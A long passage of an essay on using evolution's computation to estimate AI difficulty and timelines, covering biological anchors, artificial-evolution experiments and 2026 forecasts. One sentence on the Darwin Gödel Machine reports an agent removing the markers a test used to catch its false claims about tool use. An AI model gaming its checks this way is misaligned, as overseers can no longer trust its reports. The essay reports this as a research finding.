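AI systems have used far less computation than any of these estimates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some of the most capable, took under 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that total includes the later stage of training with rewards. A commenter there guesses that one of the largest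 models may have taken about 3 × 10^26 operations.

The evolution anchor is 10^15 times larger than the 10^26 FLOP used to train a 2026 Claude model. In Cotra's model, the world's nervous systems perform 10^25 FLOP every second, so they match that training run in ten seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt made the same comparison with GPT-4, a 2023 model that took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. They found it hard to believe that such a capable system had taken no more computation than a second or two of activity in the world's worms, and counted this as a reason to doubt the whole framework.

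The comparison shows that AI can acquire many human abilities with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. But these systems are not yet AGI, and the remaining abilities may require more computation. The systems also had human writing to learn from.

For premise 3E, the gap of 10^15 is discouraging. At 2020 prices a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so 10^41 FLOP would have cost 10^24 dollars, or roughly ten billion years of the world's economic output. Evolving AGI would therefore require a search that uses far less computation. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding natural selection's inefficiencies might save "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", and admitted that they had no good way to choose between these. Saving 5 orders would still leave the project hopeless, but saving 25 would reduce the requirement to 10^16 FLOP, which a laptop can do in a day.

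Simulating evolution might take less computation if each creature were tested briefly instead of simulated for its whole life. If a ten-second test could replace a nematode's life of about two weeks, it would cut the computation by a factor of about 100,000. Nobody knows whether such a short test could detect the early stages of general intelligence.

### Does nature's cost tell engineers anything?

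Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the anchors altogether in a 2021 essay. He argued that evolution and an AI laboratory use computation so differently that the amount one needed is little help in estimating how much the other will need. Alexander illustrated the worry with a Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that people will build spaceships once their ships are as big as the Moon. Ships were getting bigger, but greater size would not have enabled them to travel through space.

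Yudkowsky expected new methods to bring AI sooner and with less computation. When pressed for an estimate, he placed the computation needed between that of evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and that of a human childhood, in which a capable brain learns as much as it can from limited data. By Cotra's figures, that range runs from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, which is too wide to plan around. The 2026 models fall within it, near the childhood end.

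Shulman and others replied that progress in AI software has depended mostly on hardware, because researchers find good algorithms soon after they have computers fast enough to try them. If so, it is reasonable to measure computation even when the methods change. Kaplan's account of recent years fits this less well, since he credits algorithms with most of the growth in ability. But he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research.

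Forecasters can also estimate AI's computing needs without using biology. Sarma and colleagues describe Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", which estimates an upper bound on the computation needed for training from the measured relation between a network's computation and its performance. This avoids Yudkowsky's complaint about comparing laboratories with worms, but it still depends on the measured trend holding for systems much larger than any yet built.

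### What the forecast got wrong

Cotra's forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, and in 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander found that the original forecast was close on spending and the price of computing but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's later figures put the improvement at 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed that harder tasks would progress more slowly, but progress at the frontier was faster.

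Multiplying the growth in hardware by the growth in efficiency gives the growth in "effective compute", which was 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold implied by the forecast. With the corrected numbers, a later version of the model gives a date of about 2030.

Alexander's review gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which matches Erdil's estimate from sunlight, but Cotra's figure was 10^41. The error doesn't affect Alexander's argument. If we treat each anchor as a single number, the median of Cotra's distribution is about 10^33 FLOP. The evolution anchor, which has 10% of the weight, is already far above that, so moving it to 10^45, or even to 10^60, doesn't change the median. It changes only the chance that AI takes a very long time. Ahuja and Schmidt report that another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, would cut the anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary methods are so inefficient.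 That would shift the median only slightly.

### From a ceiling to a date

An upper bound on the computation AGI requires can be correct and still be of little use for predicting when AGI will arrive. If AGI requires at most 10^41 FLOP, it might require 10^27, which developers could use very soon, or 10^40, which they could not. The bound gives at best a latest date, and even that depends on how fast the available computation grows.

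The anchor is based on the algorithms of 2020. If efficiency has tripled every year since then, one operation in 2026 does the work of about 700 in 2020, and the gap between 10^26 and 10^41 shrinks from fifteen powers of ten to about twelve. The table shows how long it would take to reach two of the ceilings from that starting point.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | At 10.7-fold a year | At 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
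| 10^41 (Cotra) | 12 years | 22 years |
| 10^45 (Erdil) | 16 years | 29 years |

Raising the ceiling ten-thousandfold adds four to seven years, while the slower growth rate adds ten or more. The growth rate, which is hard to predict, therefore matters more than the exact amount of computation evolution used. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) reports that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing. If that spending kept quadrupling every year, it would exceed the world's present economic output in about six years, so its growth has to slow down.

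Algorithms might improve faster instead. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed set of code before any training with rewards. The models' errors, on a logarithmic scale, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

Small changes in such assumptions can move the latest date by decades. Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog Cold Takes that, on Cotra's growth rates, even the computation in the evolution anchor would probably become affordable this century. In 2022, Alexander tried somewhat lower figures for spending and economic growth and a slower fall in the price of computing. Under those assumptions, AI would probably not arrive this century according to the same anchor.

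## Why has artificial evolution not produced general intelligence?

Premise 3E of the evolutionary argument requires fast computers, but it also requires someone to write a program in which evolution continues until it produces intelligence. Researchers have been evolving programs and simulated creatures since the 1950s, and none of these programs or creatures has developed anything like general intelligence.

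*Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* points out that the biosphere is subject to the anthropic principle, while no simulation is. Researchers can watch a simulation fail, so the record of failed simulations, unlike the history of life, is free of the observation selection effect. How much these failures count against the idea that intelligence is easy to produce depends on why they happened.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

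The virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994 are a good illustration. Each had a body of jointed blocks and a simple brain that turned signals from its sensors into muscle forces, and it lived in a simulated three-dimensional world. The program worked like this:

1. Generate about 300 random descriptions of bodies and brains.
2. Build each creature from its description, run it for about ten seconds of simulated time, and score it. For swimmers, the score was speed.
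3. Keep the best fifth and delete the rest.
4. Refill the population with offspring of the survivors. Some are copies of one parent with random changes, and others combine the descriptions of two parents.
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat for 50 to 100 generations.

Some of Sims's creatures wriggled like water snakes, and others paddled with flippers or hopped on land. Sims designed none of these movements. But selection improves only the score, and a tall creature can reach a high speed by falling over, so Sims had to let each walker collapse before the test began.

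A hundred generations of 300 creatures, with each creature simulated for ten seconds, add up to about three and a half days of simulated life. Each run also had one fixed goal, so the creatures had nothing further to evolve once they swam well.

### Tierra

Sims's program selected which creatures reproduced. Ray (1991) argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that such artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection, and built a system called Tierra in which programs had to copy themselves. Ray wrote one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and placed it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Copying introduced random errors. When the memory was nearly full, a "reaper" deleted programs, usually the older ones and those that made the most mistakes.

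Parasites soon appeared. The original program measured its length by looking for marker patterns at its two ends, and a single error could turn the marker in front of its copying routine into an end marker. The mutant then copied only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring had no copying routine, but they could run a neighbour's. Resistant hosts evolved, and then parasites that could overcome the resistance. Other programs made parasites copy them instead of themselves. Some of these programs' descendants could reproduce only in groups, and cheats invaded the groups.

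Ray called this open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new and more complex adaptations without levelling off. But *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports that systems such as Tierra produce a rich diversity at first but "ultimately peter out".

### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

Avida, a later system, also uses programs that copy themselves, but it gives them extra running time when they perform useful calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a complex ability evolves.

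Their programs could earn rewards for nine logical functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match. The only logical operation built into the language was NAND, which outputs a 0 only where both digits are 1. A program needs at least five NANDs, in the right arrangement, to perform EQU. The shortest program the researchers wrote for it had 19 instructions.

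Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any of the functions. The researchers then varied what earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row went through more designs than the others, about 21 million each compared with 12 million. They failed because selection did not preserve the simpler functions that the others built EQU from. No particular simpler function was essential, so there were many routes to EQU.

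Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful lineage. EQU appeared after 111 genetic changes, 18 of which had reduced fitness. The change just before EQU had cut fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that change, EQU disappeared. Evolution can therefore sometimes cross a valley in Wright's landscape, at least a narrow one.

The experiment shows how much evolution depends on a path of useful intermediate steps. Lenski and colleagues answer the charge of "stacking the deck" by saying that evolutionary theory requires such a path. This defends the theory well but does not help with premise 2 of the evolutionary argument. The experimenters chose rewards that led to EQU, and nobody knows whether an equally good path led from the first nervous systems to human brains.

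### How to tell whether evolution has stopped

A population can change for ever without achieving anything new, so researchers need a way to separate adaptation from random drift. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, gave every genotype in a simulation a counter that goes up by one for each time step it survives. The reading is that genotype's *activity*. For the whole population,

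total activity = diversity × mean activity

where diversity is the number of different genotypes alive.

A useless genotype can survive for a while by luck. To allow for this, Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. Births and deaths happened at the same times in both, but in the shadow the computer chose at random which organisms reproduced and which died. The researchers counted only activity beyond what the shadow produced as adaptation.

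They distinguished three classes of evolution. In the first, there is no adaptation. In the second, new adaptations keep appearing but diversity stays within a limit. In the third, new adaptations appear and diversity grows without limit. Echo, a simulation whose agents fight, trade and mate, never got beyond the second class at any setting. The fossil record of roughly the last half billion years, analyzed using families of species in place of genotypes, fell into the third. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra, like Echo, did not reach the third class.

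Two problems weaken the comparison with fossils. The Earth has no neutral shadow, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. Younger rocks also contain more fossils, which makes diversity appear to have grown faster than it did.

The counters are also flawed, because a genotype that never changes and never dies out keeps adding to its activity. *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers can fairly easily build a system that reaches the top class without doing what they mean by open-ended evolution. It recommends measuring change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity separately. The simulation *Flow-Lenia* (2025) instead lets a component gain activity only while its share of the population is growing.

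*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that researchers still do not fully agree on how to define open-ended evolution. Dolson and colleagues, however, describe a consensus that nobody is close to building a fully open-ended system.

### Why do the runs level off?

The runs may have been too short. Ray's longest run executed 2.86 billion instructions, which took about two days on the larger computers he used. One simulation in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) executed about 3 billion instructions per second. At that speed, Ray's longest run would have taken about one second.

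Tierra also shows that evolution can look finished if a run is stopped too early. In several long runs, most programs stayed close to 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions of running time. Then, within another 1 or 2 million instructions, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over. But if computation were the only limit, the old systems should have kept producing new adaptations as computers became thousands of times faster, and they have not.

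A second explanation is that the artificial worlds are too simple. In the Avida lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced, the programs could perform all nine rewarded functions by step 306 of 344, so they would have gained nothing from evolving another. On Earth, by contrast, each new species is a new source of food, danger or shelter for others.

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested this idea by letting the tasks evolve too. POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. It randomly changes the courses and keeps the new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better. Some walkers learned to cross courses that the same training method could not solve when it trained walkers on those courses from the start.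 Skills learned on one course had become stepping stones to another, as the simpler functions had in Avida.

POET ran into a third possible limit, the way a system encodes its designs. It built its courses from a few kinds of obstacle, such as gaps and stumps, so it could vary their size and number but not create new kinds. *Enhanced POET* (2020) introduced an encoding that could describe ground of almost any shape, and the new version kept generating and solving new courses after the original had run out. This is some of the best evidence about stagnation because changing the encoding delayed it, although the walkers still learned only to walk.

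Rewarding progress toward a goal can also keep a search from reaching it. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. When they rewarded robots for getting close to the exit, most runs got stuck in dead ends near it, and only 3 of 40 solved the maze. That rose to 39 of 40 when they instead rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new. If intelligence evolves from traits that look nothing like it, selecting for intelligence from the start could fail in the same way. But this cannot explain why Tierra levelled off, because Ray gave its programs no goal.

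The last explanation is that researchers have missed some principle of evolution. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) argues that the difficulty of building open-ended systems suggests "profound philosophical or scientific blind spots". *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) lists possible missing elements, including very large spaces of possibilities, ecological interaction, and organisation at several levels.

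Experiments can separate these explanations by varying conditions separately. Dolson and colleagues describe how Lisa Soros did this with Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures that can reproduce only after they find a place matching their colour. A creature that settles becomes part of the scenery, creating new places for others to match. Soros removed this feature and two others, one at a time, and found that Chromaria needed all three to keep producing change and novelty. Her experiments don't show what would be enough for any system to do so indefinitely.

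The same approach would work on a larger scale. If lack of computation is the problem, a run a thousand times longer should produce adaptations that shorter runs of the same program never produce. If the world or the encoding is the problem, longer runs should level off at the same point until someone changes the world or the encoding. A missing principle would become the most likely explanation only if large runs with rich worlds, flexible encodings and no misleading goal still levelled off. Nobody has combined all of these conditions on a large scale. On present evidence, simple worlds and fixed encodings explain the most, since changing them has made a measurable difference.

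### How often do bacteria invent something?

Real evolution can also go a long time without a major innovation. In 1988 Richard Lenski, who later led the Avida study, put the gut bacterium *E. coli* into 12 flasks. Every day since, researchers have moved a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows for between six and seven generations. Dolson and colleagues report that after more than 60,000 generations the bacteria were still improving, along a curve with no upper limit. In some flasks, the bacteria had evolved into types that lived on different resources.

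The bacteria feed on glucose, but the liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. A population that could eat it would have a large new food supply. One of the 12 populations evolved this ability after about 31,500 generations, but none of the others had done so by generation 60,000.

The innovation arose once in about 690,000 generations, counting the 11 unsuccessful populations and the successful one up to the time it succeeded. At that rate, a single flask would take something like 290 years on average to produce it, although an estimate from one event is very uncertain. Each flask grows about 500 million new bacteria a day, so the innovation took roughly 5 × 10^13 bacteria.

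An Avida run in the 2003 study lasted about 16,000 generations with 3,600 programs in each, or about 57 million births. That is about a millionth of the number of bacteria it took to produce one citrate eater, and fewer births than occur in a single flask of bacteria in a day. If important innovations in simulations are as rare as citrate eating was in the bacteria, most runs would end long before the first one appeared.

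The innovation also depended on the population's history. Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population. Citrate eaters evolved again only from later samples, which suggests that earlier mutations had made the innovation more likely.

But citrate eating was rare partly because of the experiment's conditions. In 2016 another team put *E. coli* under strong, prolonged selection for eating citrate, and citrate eaters evolved repeatedly, in some cases within 100 generations. So a step that took one population 31,500 generations was not very hard for the species, and waiting time is again a poor guide to difficulty.

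### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida each began with a hand-written program that could copy itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead filled a "soup" with about 130,000 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a very simple programming language. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result, and separated them again. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and there was no fitness score.

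In 40% of runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. They concluded that self-copying arises mainly because programs rewrite one another.

In July 2026 a team that included two of the same researchers revised that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a new test that recognises a self-copying program as soon as it appears, before it has spread. They counted how many programs each method had to test, on average, to find one.

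| Source of the programs | Programs tested per self-copier |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs rewriting one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful byte made more common | 94,000 |

With a good choice of bytes, random sampling needed about one-fiftieth as many programs as the interacting soup to find a self-copier. Self-copiers still needed interaction to spread, but interaction was not an especially good way of finding them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that John Koza had also found self-copying programs by random search, in a different language.

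Self-copying can therefore arise easily, but only in a suitable language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. Self-copying programs are possible in SUBLEQ, and they spread quickly when the researchers added one by hand, but none arose spontaneously in billions of executions. The shortest self-copying program the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. This supports Eric Baum's view that much of evolution's success comes from a good representation.

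The choice of language also limits what can evolve later. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the soup has a fixed interpreter, so evolution can change the programs but not the rules for reading them. In the soups that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe, competing self-copying programs kept changing after they took over, but they did little except copy themselves.

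### Evolution with a trained model

The most useful recent results come from evolution that starts with human knowledge. A random change to an ordinary program usually breaks it. A language model trained on millions of programs can propose changes that mostly run and are often sensible, so the search wastes far fewer trials.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works this way. Gemini models generate changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeating a method from 1969 requires. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

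The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, applied a similar method to a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Over 80 rounds, the share of real software problems it solved on a test rose from 20% to 50%. The system kept an archive of earlier versions and sometimes built on a weaker one, which made it less likely to get stuck on a local peak. The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so evolution improved the tools and procedures around an existing intelligence. Selection again rewarded the wrong thing when the researchers scored agents on how rarely they made false claims about using tools. One agent removed the markers that the test used to detect such claims.

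Researchers can also use a trained model to judge the results. In December 2024, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues searched through artificial worlds using a model that compares pictures with text. They could look for a world that matched a written description, or for one whose pictures kept changing in new ways. They found patterns that researchers had not seen before, but the search measured novelty with a model trained on human pictures and captions, and that kind of novelty may have little to do with whether anything is adapting.

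*Evolution strategies* use random variation to adjust the settings of a neural network. The program makes n copies, adds different random noise εᵢ to the settings θ of each, and gives each copy a score Fᵢ. It then moves the settings towards the noise that scored well:

new θ = θ + α × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ) ÷ n

where α controls the size of the step and the scores are relative to the average. In September 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues improved language models with billions of settings in this way, using only 30 copies at a time. This is surprising, because a random change to so many settings should have very little effect in any useful direction. A likely explanation is that training had already brought the models to a point from which many different small changes help.

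Two months later, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues used a faster version of this evolutionary method to train a small language model, starting from random settings rather than a trained model. But they scored the settings by how well the model predicted human writing, so its knowledge still came from people.

These systems show that variation and selection are useful engineering methods once something intelligent already exists to be varied, to judge the results, or to be imitated. They don't test whether blind evolution can produce intelligence. They therefore support premise 3, which allows engineers to use any method, but they give little support to 3E if evolution has to repeat the work that led to human intelligence.

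### How much do the failures count?

Suppose that evolving intelligence from scratch takes C operations on average, and that researchers have so far used c. If success is equally likely at every moment, the chance that they would have failed is

e^(−c/C)

The longest Tierra run used about 3 × 10^9 instructions, and an Avida run in the 2003 study used about 10^10. Suppose all attempts to evolve open-ended life have together used 10^24 FLOP, or roughly three years on the fastest supercomputer of 2012. This is probably a large overestimate. If evolving intelligence takes 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate for evolution, the chance of success so far was about 10^24/10^41, or 1 in 10^17. Failure was then almost certain even if intelligence is not hard to evolve, so it should hardly change anyone's odds that intelligence is hard to evolve.

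The failures are evidence against the most optimistic version of 3E. The largest reduction Shulman and Bostrom suggested would lower the compute required to about 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have used far more than that without producing general intelligence, so none of the designs they have tried achieves a reduction close to that size.

It matters more that runs level off than that they ended without intelligence. The formula assumes that every extra operation brings another chance of success, but a system that has stopped producing anything new may gain nothing from running a million times longer. If so, an estimate of C based on nature is too low for that system, and perhaps for any system researchers know how to build.

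The failure to produce general intelligence shows a problem with artificial evolution, but not necessarily that intelligence was hard for nature to evolve. Eyes and multicellular life each evolved many times on Earth, yet no simulation that began with simple self-copying programs has produced anything comparable to an eye or the nervous system of a worm. The simulations therefore fail long before they reach the steps that separate a worm from a person. They would be good evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve if they reliably produced eyes, nerves and animals as clever as crows, but got no further.

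## How far should all this move estimates of AI's difficulty and arrival?

The failures of artificial evolution barely change the odds that intelligence was hard to evolve. Our existence, the dates of key evolutionary steps and the intelligence of other animals are more direct evidence. A worked example, in which all the numbers are illustrative, can show their combined effect.

### A worked example

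Take three hypotheses about the chance that a planet with life produces intelligence while it stays habitable:

- *common*: 9 in 10
- *rare*: 1 in a million
- *freak*: 1 in 10^20

Each starts with a probability of one third, and the universe is large enough for intelligence to arise somewhere under all three.

The rare and freak hypotheses both require luck, but they don't specify when it was needed. Suppose it was equally likely to be needed before the first nervous systems, between those and animals as clever as crows, or between such animals and humans. Engineers can probably skip whatever happened before nervous systems, so whether intelligence was easy to evolve *from the first nervous systems onwards* should matter more to them than whether it is common. The starting probability that it was easy from that point is 1/3 (intelligence is common) + 2/3 × 1/3 (luck was needed, but only before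 nervous systems), or 56%.

Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence changes nothing.

Our arrival date, about four-fifths of the way through the habitable window, counts against the common hypothesis. If we treat the whole route as one step with a constant chance of happening, a 90% chance of success means that the window is 2.3 times as long as the average wait. Many planets would then have produced intelligence earlier. Compared with a hypothesis that makes every date equally probable, the common hypothesis gives our date a relative probability of

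2.3 × e^(−2.3 × 0.8) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.4

The rare and freak hypotheses both make every date equally probable, so the date cannot distinguish them.

Clever animals would almost certainly exist outside the human line unless the luck in our evolution came between the first nervous systems and intelligence like a crow's, in which case they almost certainly would not. Because they do exist, the rare and freak hypotheses lose a third of their probability.

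The short time since our line split from that of chimpanzees is also useful evidence. Suppose that half of the probability that luck was needed between crows and humans belongs to a step that first became possible in our ape ancestors. Our history counts against such a step by about 100 to 1.

| Evidence, added in turn | Common | Rare | Freak | Easy from the first nervous systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
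| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 56% |
| We exist | 33% | 33% | 33% | 56% |
| Our arrival date | 17% | 42% | 42% | 44% |
| Clever animals | 23% | 38% | 38% | 62% |
| The short time since chimpanzees | 29% | 36% | 36% | 76% |

Premise 2 of the evolutionary argument ends up slightly less probable than it began, but the outlook for engineers has improved, because the odds that intelligence was easy to evolve from the first nervous systems rose from 1.25:1 to about 3:1. Shulman and Bostrom similarly reason that the probability that intelligence was hard to evolve is the sum of the probabilities of the different ways it could have been hard, so ruling out some of them lowers the total. They concluded that SSA offers a mixed picture and "perhaps moderate support".

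SIA changes the result because it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by that hypothesis's chance of producing observers. This makes the common hypothesis 900,000 times as probable as the rare one before the evidence from dates and animals is considered, and that evidence reduces the ratio only to about 700,000 to 1. If most observers like us are simulated, however, SIA supports the common and rare hypotheses roughly equally and greatly lowers the probability of only the freak one. The common hypothesis then has a probability of about 44%, and the figure for engineers is about 81%.

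Our existence therefore matters most under simple SIA, while the starting assumptions matter most under SSA. For example, adding three more freak hypotheses under SSA, with chances of 1 in 10^40, 10^60 and 10^80 and the same starting weight as the others, cuts the final probability of the common hypothesis from 29% to 14%. The figure for engineers falls only from 76% to 71%, because it depends mainly on where the luck was needed.

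If all the luck came before nervous systems, the common hypothesis ends at a probability of 17%, but intelligence was certainly easy to evolve from that point on. If none of it did, the common hypothesis and easy evolution after nervous systems each have a probability of 44%. The result also depends on when a species like ours became possible. If it had to wait for oxygen until 0.4 billion years ago, we arrived early in a window of 1.4 billion years. Our arrival date then slightly favours the common hypothesis, which ends at 57% instead of 29%.

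### What luck would cost in computation

The evolution anchor, about 10^41 FLOP, measures the computation done by animal nervous systems on one planet where intelligence evolved. Ege Erdil pointed out that if intelligence doesn't evolve on most planets, the computation on one where it did is a poor guide to how much a person would need to repeat the result.

If a planet has a chance p of producing intelligence in its habitable window, someone simulating many planets in parallel, each from scratch, would need about 1/p of them. With p = 10^-20, that raises the compute required from 10^41 to 10^61 FLOP.

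One much longer run can be far cheaper, because it keeps the steps it has already completed. With N hard steps, the chance of success grows as the Nth power of the time available, so running k times as long multiplies the chance by k^N. Success becomes roughly an even bet when k^N × p is about 1, which gives

k ≈ p^(−1/N)

| Hard steps (N) | How many times longer to run, if p = 10^-20 | Computation (FLOP) |
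|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 4 | 10^5 | 10^46 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |

With a single hard step, a long run has no earlier progress to keep, so it costs as much as the parallel runs.

Erdil derived the figure of 10^-20 from the distances between expanding civilisations in the model of Hanson and colleagues. He assumed about ten hard steps and thought the resulting correction fairly unimportant. Ahuja and Schmidt put the correction at up to a factor of 10^6, which would raise the anchor to as much as 10^47 FLOP. In the formula, a factor of 10^6 corresponds to slightly more than three hard steps. Hanson and colleagues consider 3 to 12 steps plausible. With their middle value of six, the run would be about 2,000 times longer.

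Six powers of ten may be too low a maximum, because the formula works only if the steps are about equally hard. Suppose that three of four steps each had about a 1 in 10 chance per window, and the fourth accounted for the rest of the improbability. That step alone would typically take about 4 × 10^15 windows, and a run 10^5 times longer would almost certainly get stuck there. Hanson's lock example showed why we cannot use the dates to determine whether the steps were about equally hard.

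Extra time also doesn't help with a step that can be tried only once per planet. If such a step had a 10^-10 chance of success, and four equally hard steps had a combined chance of another 10^-10, the search would need about 10^10 planets, each running about 300 times as long as Earth did. That is about 3 × 10^12 times the original computation.

For some steps, the chance of success grows faster with time than it does for an ordinary hard step. Hanson and colleagues imagine that an intelligent species needs the right kind of hand, eye, stomach and other parts, and that evolution steadily adds to the kinds available. If new species combine these parts at random, the chance of getting n of them right by time t grows as t^n, so one such step counts as n hard steps in the formula.

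The correction also assumes that the hard steps concern intelligence. If the hard steps were instead the origin of life or of complex cells, a simulation that starts with simple nervous systems needs no correction. If engineers could recognise when a simulated planet had completed a hard step, they could copy that planet and continue from there. Parallel runs would then take about as much computing in total as one long run, but the engineers would need a reliable test for the early stages of intelligence.

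### Why difficulty does not give a date

Even a correct estimate of the computation AGI needs must be combined with a rate of progress to give an arrival date. Each extra power of ten takes about a year at the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Epoch AI measured, and nearly two at the 3.6-fold growth in Cotra's forecast. Erdil's correction therefore delays reaching the evolution anchor by two to four years with ten hard steps, and by five to nine with four. With one hard step, the delay is 19 to 36 years, if growth could continue for that long.

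Forecasts can also move a long way with no new evidence about difficulty. In 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten, Tom Davidson moved the median date in Cotra's model from 2053 to 2043 by adding the possibility that AI could speed up its own development. By contrast, removing every anchor except the one based on a human brain that plans hours to days ahead would barely change the model's estimates.

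A bound on difficulty also doesn't show whether anyone will do the work. If governments stopped AI research, AGI might never arrive, however easy it was to build. Premise 4 needs evidence about money, computers, researchers and politics, which the history of life doesn't provide.

### Evidence from AI systems themselves

By late 2026, forecasters had more direct evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

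The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its dates on how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

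They now expect that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would more than meet the definition of AGI. Simple extrapolations of research ability, automation and the help AI gives to staff put the replacement of researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to histories that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

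These forecasts could easily be wrong. They depend most on one estimate with a wide range, and some of the other evidence is staff's own judgments of how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and reached no firm conclusion about why their earlier model had failed.

The forecasts have also been unstable. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasters' dates only slightly, and the sharp change came three months later. The August update also replaced much of their method. They had been extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but had found that nobody knew what length would amount to full automation.

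Other forecasters reacted to the same METR report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon. But he also notes many sceptics.

Direct evidence still outweighs the evolutionary kind. We can add it to the worked example by assuming, again for illustration, that AI as capable as that of late 2026 was 100 times as likely to exist by then if building AGI is not extremely difficult as if it is. Someone who ignored evolution and started at odds of 1.25 to 1 that AGI is not extremely difficult would now be at 125 to 1, a probability of 99.2%. Someone who had first used the dates and animals to reach about 3.2 to 1 would be at about 320 to 1, or 99.7%. The evolutionary evidence therefore adds only about half a percentage point now, whereas in 2012, when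 Shulman and Bostrom wrote, it could move a person from 56% to 76%.

A sceptic can reply that AI's successes so far do not show how hard the remaining abilities are. Evolution may still help us estimate that, depending on which abilities are missing. If AI lacks an animal's ability to keep learning from experience, crows and octopuses are evidence that this ability does not require extraordinary luck to evolve. But clever animals provide little evidence about how hard the missing ability is if only humans have it.

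### Does AI's progress show what was easy for evolution?

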